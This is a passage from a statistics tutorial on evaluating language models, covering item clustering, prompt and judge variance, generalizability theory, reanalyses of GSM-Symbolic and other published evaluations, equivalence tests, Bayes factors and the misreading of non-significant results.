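The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a published finding that 56% of very attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = .015). The 8-point difference had a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on the sex ratio at birth had found effects of about 1 point, and up to 3 points under extreme conditions such as famine. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect eightfold on average. At 0.3 points, it would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. The study had nearly 3,000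 respondents, so even a large sample can be far too small to measure a small effect.

Choosing the number of items based on the effect in an earlier significant study can make a new sentence set too small. If the true effect is 1 bit and the earlier study had twelve items and a standard error of 0.64 bits, only an estimate above 1.4 bits would have been significant, so any significant estimate would have been too large. A researcher who plans for an effect of 1.5 bits would use 20 items when 41 are needed.

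*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates are of limited use for designing or interpreting a study. If an effect of exactly zero is implausible, it recommends testing against the smallest effect that matters. To assess exaggeration, it recommends the critical effect size instead, the smallest estimate that could be significant (49 ms in the example). In the post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025), who co-wrote that critique, calls the idea of sign errors conceptually incoherent. In a reply below the post, Gelman still recommends a design analysis before almost any study and considers a power calculation potentially misleading without these error rates.

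The two sides would give similar advice about the reading experiment. An estimate must be at least 49 ms to be significant, so anyone who thinks the true effect is near 25 ms should not run the study with 20 items. Researchers can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true effect, but they need such a guess to work out how misleading a significant result would be.

If the choice of sentences exaggerated an effect, a replication with the same sentences cannot correct the exaggeration. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new but comparable stimuli for replications, and often more of them than in the original study.

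### Variants of a sentence and sentences written by a language model

Templates make it quicker to write 157 items, but sentences from the same template tend to show similar effects because they share much of what makes them easy or hard for the language model. For example, a researcher could get 120 sentences by filling 12 templates with ten sets of words each, but those sentences would not be independent items.

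Let ρ be the share of the variance in effects that comes from differences between frames, and k the number of variants per frame. Then n sentences are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If effects have a standard deviation of 2 bits between frames and 1 bit between variants of a frame, ρ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The 120 sentences then give as much information about the mean effect as 120/8.2, or about 15, independent sentences, barely more than the 12 frames. If ρ were 0.1, they would give as much as 63.

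Benchmarks have the same structure when several questions refer to one passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests, with some passages harder than others. With few questions, the usual confidence interval was too narrow, even with the standard correction for clustered data. For a hand-built set, averaging the scores of each frame's variants avoids the problem. The variants still show whether an effect holds when the words within a frame change.

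The same question applies to sentences written by a language model. A model can write 200 in a few minutes, but if they reuse a handful of verbs, names and sentence frames, they may give only as much information as a much smaller number of independent sentences. A researcher can check this by counting the distinct verbs and frames, then grouping the sentences by verb or frame to estimate ρ.

Adding more sentences will not remove the bias that can arise when a language model writes them. A model usually writes sentences to which it assigns high probability, so its set may leave out the rarer words on which it fails. That could raise scores in the same way as the hand-picked verbs that Newman and colleagues replaced. Having a different model write the sentences reduces this risk only if the two models do not assign high probability to the same sentences. It is safer to draw the verbs and nouns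 at random from a word list and have the model write sentences around them. Native speakers should then check the pairs, and comparison with a small hand-written set can show whether the generated sentences produce an effect of similar size.

### Prompts, judges and other sources of error

More items make an interval narrower, but they do not correct an error that affects every item. Suppose the wording of a prompt typically shifts a language model's accuracy by 3 points either way. A researcher uses one wording to estimate the average accuracy over all reasonable wordings, and the true average is 80%. With 20 items, the usual standard error is 9 points, so the shift hardly matters. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval contains the true average 55% of the time. With 10,000 items, that falls to 20%.

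Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated this problem in evaluations where a second language model, called a judge, scores the answers. The scores varied with the prompt wording, the judge and the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. As the number of items grew, the share of simple 95% intervals, calculated from the spread between items alone, that contained the true value fell from 42% to 7%.

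Using three prompt wordings and adding a random effect for them raised coverage to about 55%, and doing the same with three judges raised it to about 85%. Messing rescaled the variances for illustration, so these percentages are not forecasts for other evaluations. Coverage started low because the simulated effects of prompts and judges were large compared with the noise from items. For a few dozen sentences scored by their probabilities, with no judge, the number of items will usually be the more serious limit.

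Which source of variation matters most depends on the task. In a safety test with 141 items, Messing combined five prompt wordings, three judges, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for 4%. Using three wordings and three judges without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each. The full design would cost about 13 times as much and reduce the error by only another 3%. The five wordings were deliberately similar, so 4% is probably an underestimate for prompts in general.

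In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) also found that repeats contributed little. They had four language models answer questions about texts in several languages and sampled five answers to each question. A model's score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, but between repeated runs by less than 1 point on average. Five runs in one language therefore reveal very little about how well the model does in another.

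### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing have long used generalizability theory to decide which of these conditions to sample more. The theory treats each condition of a measurement, such as the prompt or the judge, as a separate source of variance. Researchers first estimate the variances in an initial study, usually with a mixed-effects model that has a random intercept for each condition and each combination of conditions. They then calculate how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of prompts, judges and runs.

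Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with artificial data. Three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs per wording, which makes 7,200 ratings. The usual check compares repeated runs of the same model using the same wording. Agreement was .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect, so the ratings looked highly reliable.

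The variances show what the check missed. Real differences between the requests had a variance of 1.089. The language models disagreed about which requests were better (0.154), the wordings changed the order too (0.052), and so did particular combinations of language model and wording (0.072). Variation between runs added 0.108. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences:

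1.089 / (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

Comparing repeated runs counts every variance except the last as a real difference, because one language model with one wording makes the same misjudgements each time. The result is then 1.367/1.475 = 0.93. Dividing each source of error by the number of conditions it averages over gives the coefficient for other designs:

| Wordings | Language models | Runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
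|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 |

Kishore chose the variances, so the table illustrates the calculation and is not evidence about real language models. The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. First, estimates from three language models are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the variance between their average ratings runs from 0.02 to 4.1. Second, high reliability does not mean that the ratings are right. The artificial language models gave longer requests higher ratings than human raters did. No reliability or agreement figure revealed this, but a regression of the gap between the two sets of ratings on request length did.

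*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies the theory to real results from AI agents. The question is whether a benchmark would rank the underlying language models in the same order with different tasks and different scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and a scaffold that suits one language model may not suit another. If σ²_M is the variance of real differences between language models, σ²_MA the variance of these mismatches and A the number of scaffolds, then unlimited tasks would still leave reliability at:

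σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/A)

Here the tasks are plentiful, but the small number of scaffolds limits the comparison, as the 20 items limited the reading experiment. Even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a language model with its own scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, because the scaffold is then part of what the benchmark measures.

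Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Similarly, if language models differ in which constructions they handle well, 200 sentences spread over ten constructions will support a claim about grammar in general better than 200 sentences on subject-verb agreement. For a claim about agreement alone, all 200 should test agreement.

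## What changes when published evaluations are reanalysed?

Researchers have also used these methods to reanalyse evaluations published by others. These test sets contain maths questions, medical abstracts and reasoning tasks instead of hand-built sentences, but the statistical problems are the same.

### Fifty versions of 100 maths questions

GSM8K is a popular test of school maths questions that need only basic arithmetic. The questions are public, so language models may have seen them in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. In one original question, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The model must work out how many balls the tube held. One variant has 71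 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all.

Of the 25 language models tested, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps they have seen instead of reasoning logically.

Their significance test compared the 50 scores on the variants with the single score on the originals. For example, Gemma 2 9B got 87 of the 100 originals right and averaged 79.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points across the 50 sets. The standard error of the average is 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, so t is 7.9/0.42, or about 19.

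This calculation treats the 87% as exact, but each original question is only one possible version of its template, and a language model that had never seen it could still get it right by luck. A fairer comparison treats the originals as a 51st set, using the same formula that compared a language model with individual people. The standard error is then 2.99 × √(1 + 1/50) = 3.02 points, which gives a t of 2.6 and a p-value of about .01. With 5,000 sets of variants instead of 50, the t from the first calculation would rise to 187, while this one would hardly change.

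The first reanalysis used only the published totals. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov compared each language model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance variation in both. Three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. They also tested one language model from each of seven families together and found weak evidence of a general drop, with p = .047 for the largest in each family and p = .078 for the smallest. They did not have the answers to individual questions, so they could not match each original with its variants, which would have made the comparison more precise.

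### A random intercept for each question

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, had those answers because they ran the test again. They used 20 of the 25 language models and fitted this logistic regression to each one:

`correct ~ variant + (1 | template)`

Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time to get p-values and intervals. Eight of the 20 language models did significantly worse on the variants. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for its original. The last two columns come from a second regression that also accounts for the size of the numbers.

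| Language model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p | Odds ratio, number size controlled | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | <.001 | 0.31 | <.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | .013 | 0.59 | .239 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | .024 | 0.40 | .013 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | .025 | 0.66 | .207 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | .026 | 0.45 | .013 |
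| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | .030 | 0.49 | .081 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | .042 | 0.49 | .046 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | .043 | 0.58 | .133 |

Running 20 tests can be expected to produce about one false positive even if no language model has a real drop. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

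The other 12 language models may have had a drop too. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The score on 100 originals has a standard error of about 3 points, so a study like this would detect a true drop of 5 points less than 40% of the time. If all 20 models had a true drop of that size, we would expect about eight significant results. Making more variants would not help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the originals. A more precise study needs more original questions, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319.

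The regression has no random slope, which would be hard to estimate because each original question has only one answer. Resampling whole templates partly makes up for this, because the interval widens if the drop differs between templates.

The standard test fits the regression once and assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. It disagreed with the resampled test in 14 of 132 cases, and in 11 of these only the standard test gave a significant result. In the main comparison, it would have added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct to the eight language models. The fit for Gemma 2 2B had not converged, and only 1,207 of its 2,000 resamples gave a clean fit. Discarding the others may have biased its result.

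This was a new run with the same questions, so some differences from the original study have nothing to do with statistics. Accuracy on the variants differed by up to 27 points between the two studies, perhaps because the model versions or prompt details had changed. The original table may also contain errors. It lists identical averages and standard deviations on the variants for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and likewise for Llama 3 8B. The two base models account for two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found. In the new run, Gemma 7B's accuracy barely dropped on the variants (from 48.0% to 47.7%), and Llama 3 8B did worse on them instead of better.

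Długosz and colleagues left out the four proprietary systems, all from OpenAI, because of cost and practicality, and one open-weight language model for technical reasons. The 20 systems they kept are all old now and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are not evidence about current systems.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers but judged that the range had not increased significantly. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts digits, and found a clear shift (p < .001). The original bouncy-ball question totals 5.1 and the variant 7.4.

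The template for that question only allows totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% with smaller, more realistic ones. That gap is close to the 5.9-point drop in the original study, but it comes from a single template, and the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct was less than one point.

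Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked arithmetic, and found that Gemma 2 9B's written calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on the original test and 98.3% on the variants. For a question with four calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, so arithmetic probably explains part of the drop.

Four of the eight drops were no longer significant when number size was included in the regression. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to explain much of its drop. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, while p rose from .030 to .081. Its estimated drop is nearly as large as before, so it would be wrong to say that number size explains it.

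Długosz and colleagues then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which asked for Python code. Five of the eight language models had no significant drop with any of the new prompts. This may overstate how much the prompt matters, because they retested only language models with significant drops, and chance tends to exaggerate such drops. Llama 3 8B is also doubtful because, with one of the new prompts, its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, and the odds ratio for the variants was 0.56, close to the earlier 0.49.

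The evidence is stronger for phi-2. Its score fell from 63% to 46% with a prompt that set out the known quantities and the goal in words, but rose slightly, to 66.6%, when the model wrote simple code and a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests that phi-2 could often set up the calculation but made mistakes carrying it out.

### The reply to the first reanalysis

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues rejected Ivanova and colleagues' assumption that each answer is like the toss of a weighted coin. They argued that a student who has mastered primary-school maths but no secondary-school maths will always get exactly half marks on a test that mixes the two equally, and that a true reasoner should likewise solve every renamed version of a question or none of them. They accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and left readers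 to decide which assumptions are better.

This is a good defence of the claim that language models are inconsistent, since a single question that a model solves and then fails when the names change is enough to show it. The new run also found a lot of inconsistency, although its variants changed the numbers too. Gemma 2 27B was always right or always wrong on 56 of the 100 templates, and Gemma 7B on only 10.

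The claim that the original questions are easier because they leaked into training, by contrast, depends on comparing two averages. Luck on the 100 original questions can produce a difference between them, because the inconsistency that Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise makes the score on the originals uncertain.

### A significant drop with ambiguous questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the questions, for example that five of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy was significant for all the language models.

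*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new run with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with remarks were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 1,000 variants, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose remark a sensible reader might take into account, such as a remark that the same item had cost less last month. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not significant.

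A sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The filter is also debatable, since Claude Opus, used as a second judge, would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. But the drop was not significant with either filter. The original drop was real here, and the dispute is over whether the questions had clear answers, which a mixed-effects model cannot settle.

### The same prompt 250 times

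A medical study asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each of 30 research abstracts. The study paired every abstract with each of 30 university names, ten each from a top, middle and low tier, and ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times, for 225,000 answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier name, 37.5% with a middle-tier name and 36.7% with a low-tier name. A test that treated all the answers as independent found significant bias.

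Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, analysed the same data with and without random effects for abstract and university:

| Comparison with the middle tier | Without random effects | With random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < .001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = .27 |
| Low tier, odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = .002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = .36 |

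Answers to the same combination were very similar, with an intraclass correlation (the ρ in the formula for sentence variants) of 0.69. The 250 answers therefore carry about as much information as 250/(1 + 249 × 0.69) = 1.45 independent ones. Gallo and colleagues also analysed data from an earlier study with five prompting strategies and found that rewording the prompt did not make answers more independent, as the correlation there was 0.73.

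The original study suggested that repeated answers might count as independent, given how complex and random a language model is. This holds for claims about these particular names and abstracts, but not for claims about prestigious universities in general, because the study had only ten universities in each tier and 30 abstracts.

When Gallo and colleagues added the random effects, the odds ratios moved slightly away from 1 and the intervals became much wider. They describe this as a reversal, from a highly significant finding to no evidence of bias. But an odds ratio of 1.22, the top of the new interval, would raise an abstract's chance of acceptance from 50% to 55%, and the data are too weak to show whether GPT-3.5 has a general bias of that size or none at all. Gallo and colleagues recommend adding abstracts, and the study would need more universities too.

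### Prompting techniques on new tasks

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested claims about prompting on new tasks instead of reanalysing old data. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*. They picked 150 error-free tasks from each of five benchmarks and gave all 750 to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with and without each prompting technique.

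Adding "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy by about 36% on average in an earlier study, but here the average gain was zero. Telling the model it was an expert raised accuracy by 1 point (p = .21), and adding emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" had a similarly small effect. Repeating the question gave a significant gain only for the two Llama 3 models.

Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated one published result. The study that introduced emotional phrases had reported a 115% relative improvement on one benchmark for the best of 11 phrases. The average improvement over all 11 was 4.42%.

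The new results are strong evidence against large gains for these language models and tasks. For the expert prompt, a gain of 1 point with p = .21 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 2.6 points. But the earlier studies may still have been right about the older models they tested. Vaugrante and colleagues note that newer models often reason step by step without being asked, which leaves less for the prompt to add.

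Their test was also weak at detecting small gains. It treated the answers with and without a technique as two separate groups, although they came from the same tasks. On one benchmark, emotional phrases raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3 by 8.7 points, or 13 more correct answers out of 150, and the unpaired test gave p = .16. If the phrases had corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones, an exact paired test would have given p = .02. With all 750 tasks and an accuracy of around 80%, the unpaired test would detect a gain of 2.7 points only about a quarter of the time. That is the average gain reported for repeating the question to GPT models.

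## What may be said when a difference is not significant?

Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant gain from telling a language model that it was an expert. That could mean that the prompt does nothing useful, or that the study was too small to detect its effect. A p-value above .05 means only that the researcher did not detect an effect, so it cannot distinguish between the two. To call an effect negligible, the researcher needs evidence that it is smaller than some stated size. Often the data support neither an effect nor its absence, and the right conclusion is that the result is inconclusive.

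Suppose the researcher in the twelve-item example had never written the sentence that scored 5.6 bits. The other eleven items have a mean difference of 1.13 bits with a standard error of 0.57, so t(10) = 1.97, p = .08, and the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 2.40 bits. Suppose also that the researcher decided before scoring that a preference of less than 1 bit, which makes one version less than twice as probable as the other, is too small to matter. The interval includes both zero and 2 bits, a fourfold difference in probability, so the researcher has shown neither that there is an effect nor that it is negligible.

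The table adds the full set of twelve sentences and two invented results for eleven sentences. The reason for using a 90% interval to judge negligibility is given below.

| Average (bits) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a limit of ±1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (eleven sentences) | −0.15 to 2.40 | 0.09 to 2.16 | The data cannot tell |
| 1.50 (all twelve) | 0.1 to 2.9 | 0.35 to 2.65 | There is an effect, but it may be negligible |
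| 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.77 | −0.44 to 0.64 | Any effect is negligible |
| 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.14 to 0.86 | There is an effect, and it is negligible |

The first two rows differ by one sentence, and only one of the rows is called significant, but the uncertainty about the size of the effect is almost the same in both.

Researchers often skip these distinctions. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles, from ten journals, that mentioned a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles present the result as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real one. Their count includes softer wording such as "the groups were similar", which some readers would accept. But none of the 599 articles stated the smallest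 effect its researchers would care about, so readers can't tell from even the softer claims how small a difference counted as similar.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the limit and tries to reject it. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For the eleven sentences it goes like this:

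1. Fix the limit, here ±1 bit, before seeing the scores.
2. Test whether the average is significantly below +1. The distance is (1.13 − 1)/0.57 = 0.22 standard errors in the wrong direction, so p = .59.
3. Test whether the average is significantly above −1. The distance is (1.13 + 1)/0.57 = 3.7 standard errors, so p = .002.
4. Report the larger p-value, .59. Both tests must be significant to show that the effect lies between the limits.

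Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the limits gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side.

The weak point of an equivalence test is the limit, since anyone can show equivalence by choosing a wide enough one. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, work through an invented trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. Pain fell by 1.9 mm more in the meditation group, on a 100 mm scale, and the difference was not significant (p = .10). They set the limit at 9 mm, the smallest change that patients notice, and the equivalence test succeeded easily at their strict 1% level. But they had planned the size of the trial around a smallest worthwhile effect of 0.30 standard deviations, about 4.5 mm. Both limits are defensible, but with the smaller one the test would have narrowly failed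 (p = .013).

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends fixing the equivalence limits in advance. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a limit of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for limits of 5 and 7 points, but a result that passes at 3 must pass at any wider limit, so a narrower limit would have told readers more.

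*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, treats a language model's scores in the two languages as practically equivalent if they are within 10 points of each other. All 12 models that scored above the floor met this limit, although a paired test found a significant difference between the languages for four of them. Those differences were at most 4.8 points, so the paper calls them distinguishable but practically equivalent. The limit is reasonable for the paper's purpose, since 10 points is also the tolerance for its difficulty levels, but a difference of 4.8 points might matter to a reader who wants to rank language models.

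One way to avoid choosing a limit is to report the tightest one at which the test would succeed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, does this for its null results. For the eleven sentences, the tightest limit is 2.16 bits, the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. Readers can then decide whether an effect of that size would matter to them.

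An equivalence test, like any other test, also needs the right unit of analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points from a comparison of three runs. As the paper acknowledges, those runs differ only through randomness on the server, so they give little evidence about new problems. A paired test on the 5,000 problems would have been better and needed no further queries, but the researchers had not linked each problem's results across the two conditions.

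Even with the right unit, the test needs many items. If the true average were zero and the sentences varied as much as the original twelve did, the test would need about 44 sentences to have 80% power to show that the effect is below 1 bit. If the true average were 0.5 bits, it would need about 123, because the estimate would lie closer to the 1-bit limit.

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run and then claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026) checked 16 such claims in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. None had stated a limit in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for its own tasks.

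Singh also compared two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 GSM8K questions, with five repetitions. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Those disagreements nearly cancelled out in the average difference, but they still add to its uncertainty. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions. That is too few, because the formula doesn't account for the estimate missing the limits on either side. If the true difference is zero, 2,730 questions give about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes about 3,780.

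### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For the eleven sentences, the null hypothesis is that the true average is exactly zero. The alternative has to say which effects are plausible, and this is the prior. Suppose it is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 bits. A rough calculation, which treats the standard error of 0.57 as exactly known, has three steps:

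1. Under the null hypothesis, averages from sets of eleven sentences scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.57. The height of that curve at 1.13 is 0.10.
2. Under the alternative, the true effect varies as well, so the averages scatter with a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.57²) = 2.08. The height of that curve at 1.13 is 0.17.
3. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the unrounded heights, 1.7 in favour of an effect.

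Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of an effect at 62%. Harms and Lakens cite a convention that treats Bayes factors between 1 and 3 as barely worth mentioning. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also favour the null hypothesis, which makes it attractive for null results. The weak point is the prior:

| Standard deviation of the prior (bits) | Bayes factor for an effect | Bayes factor for no effect |
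|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Every row uses the same data. A wide prior puts most of its probability on effects of 5 or 10 bits, which the data rule out, so the alternative predicts the data badly and the comparison favours the null hypothesis. A researcher who wants to report "no effect" can do so by choosing a wide prior. More data make the estimated effect less sensitive to the prior, but the comparison still depends on it.

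Harms and Lakens also calculated a Bayes factor for their invented trial, with a prior based on earlier studies of therapy for back pain. It favoured the null hypothesis by 2.95 to 1, which is weak evidence, although the equivalence test on the same patients had succeeded easily. The two results do not conflict, because the equivalence test ruled out effects above 9 mm, while the Bayes factor compared an effect of exactly zero with effects like those of other therapies.

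Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, also found that the Bayes factor varied strongly across ten real replications of a sentence-reading effect. People read the verb faster in "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen" than in "The key to the cabinet are in the kitchen", although both are ungrammatical. Single studies gave little evidence, while all ten together gave strong evidence. Reporting a Bayes factor instead of a p-value therefore does not make results from a small sentence set more conclusive.

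For mixed-effects models, the software also estimates the Bayes factor by random sampling, so it can change when the researcher reruns the same analysis. Schad and colleagues got stable values from one common method with 10,000 samples but less stable values with the default of 2,000. They advise running the analysis at least twice. A researcher who uses Bayes factors should also report them for several priors, as in the table.

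### "Marginal" and "trending" results

Many researchers would describe the eleven sentences as showing a "marginally significant" preference. Olsson-Collentine, van Assen and Hartgerink (2019), in *The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time*, searched 44,200 articles and found 42,504 p-values between .05 and .10. Almost 40% of these p-values had such wording nearby, and the share ranged from 30% in clinical psychology to 45% in organisational psychology.

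Whether the term "marginally significant" is becoming more common depends on whether one counts articles or p-values. Pritschet, Powell and Horne found in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* that articles from 2010 were about 2.5 times as likely to use the wording as articles from 1970. But articles now contain more p-values, so each article has more chances to use it. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that the share of p-values described in this way was stable or falling in every discipline between 1985 and 2016.

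Medical researchers do the same. Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, searched for 505 phrases of this kind and found at least one in 8.65% of the trials. The most common was "marginally significant", which appeared in 7,735 trials. Others included "a strong trend" and "failed to reach statistical significance". The median p-value reported with these phrases was .06.

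The argument for such wording is that the threshold is arbitrary. Results with p = .052 and p = .048 are hardly different, so reporting the first as nothing and the second as a discovery misleads the reader. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, extends the argument to much larger differences in p. Results of p = .2 and p = .005 lie 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.5. The difference between two identical experiments has a standard error of 1.4, so this gap is about what chance alone would produce.

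That is an argument against sorting results by p-value at all, and it doesn't support adding a category between significant and not significant. Gelman (2016), in a post about Pritschet and colleagues' article, calls the sorting terrible and recommends comparing the sizes of effects. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues advise against "marginally significant" because p-values between .05 and .10 are weak evidence. P-values just below .05 are weak evidence too. In experimental economics, according to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), a finding with p = .05 has only about a one-in-four chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size.

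"Trend" is worse than "marginal" because it suggests movement. *The trends for the "trend toward significance" in the pediatric literature* points out that statistics has no such concept, although it does have tests for trends over time or dose. The word also implies that more data would make the result significant. Scientifically Sound's *implying theres a trend to statistical significance is not trendy* (2017) summarises work by Wood and colleagues showing that p-values near the threshold are quite likely to rise when researchers collect more data. With the eleven sentences, the p-value of .08 would rise if a twelfth sentence had an effect below about zero, as three of the eleven did.

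Reporting the interval makes the word "marginal" unnecessary. "1.13 bits, 95% interval −0.15 to 2.40" shows that the estimate is positive, that zero is inside the interval but near its lower end, and that the effect could be large.

### Significant for one language model but not for another

Researchers often find a significant effect in one language model but not in another, and conclude that the models differ. Gelman (2005) explains the mistake with two invented experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10 (p = .012), and the other an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is far from significant. The difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. This is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so the two experiments are quite consistent with each other. Gelman and Stern (2006) developed the point in *The Difference Between "Significant"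 and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference. Gelman's 2016 post quotes a review by Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers of 513 neuroscience articles. Among the articles that compared two effects, 78 tested the difference and 79 only noted that one effect was significant and the other was not.

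The formula with √(10² + 10²) applies to independent experiments. Two language models usually score the same sentences, so the right test is paired by item. Let language model A have the twelve original differences, with an average of 1.5 bits and p = .04. Language model B scores the same sentences, and its differences, in the same order, are:

1.0, 2.2, 0.6, −2.3, 2.2, 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, 3.6, −0.3, −1.8, 1.3

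B's average is 0.8 bits with p = .15, so the effect is significant for A and not for B. Subtracting B's value from A's for each sentence gives:

3.1, −1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 3.4, −2.2, −0.5, 1.9, −0.6, −1.8, 2.4, 1.7

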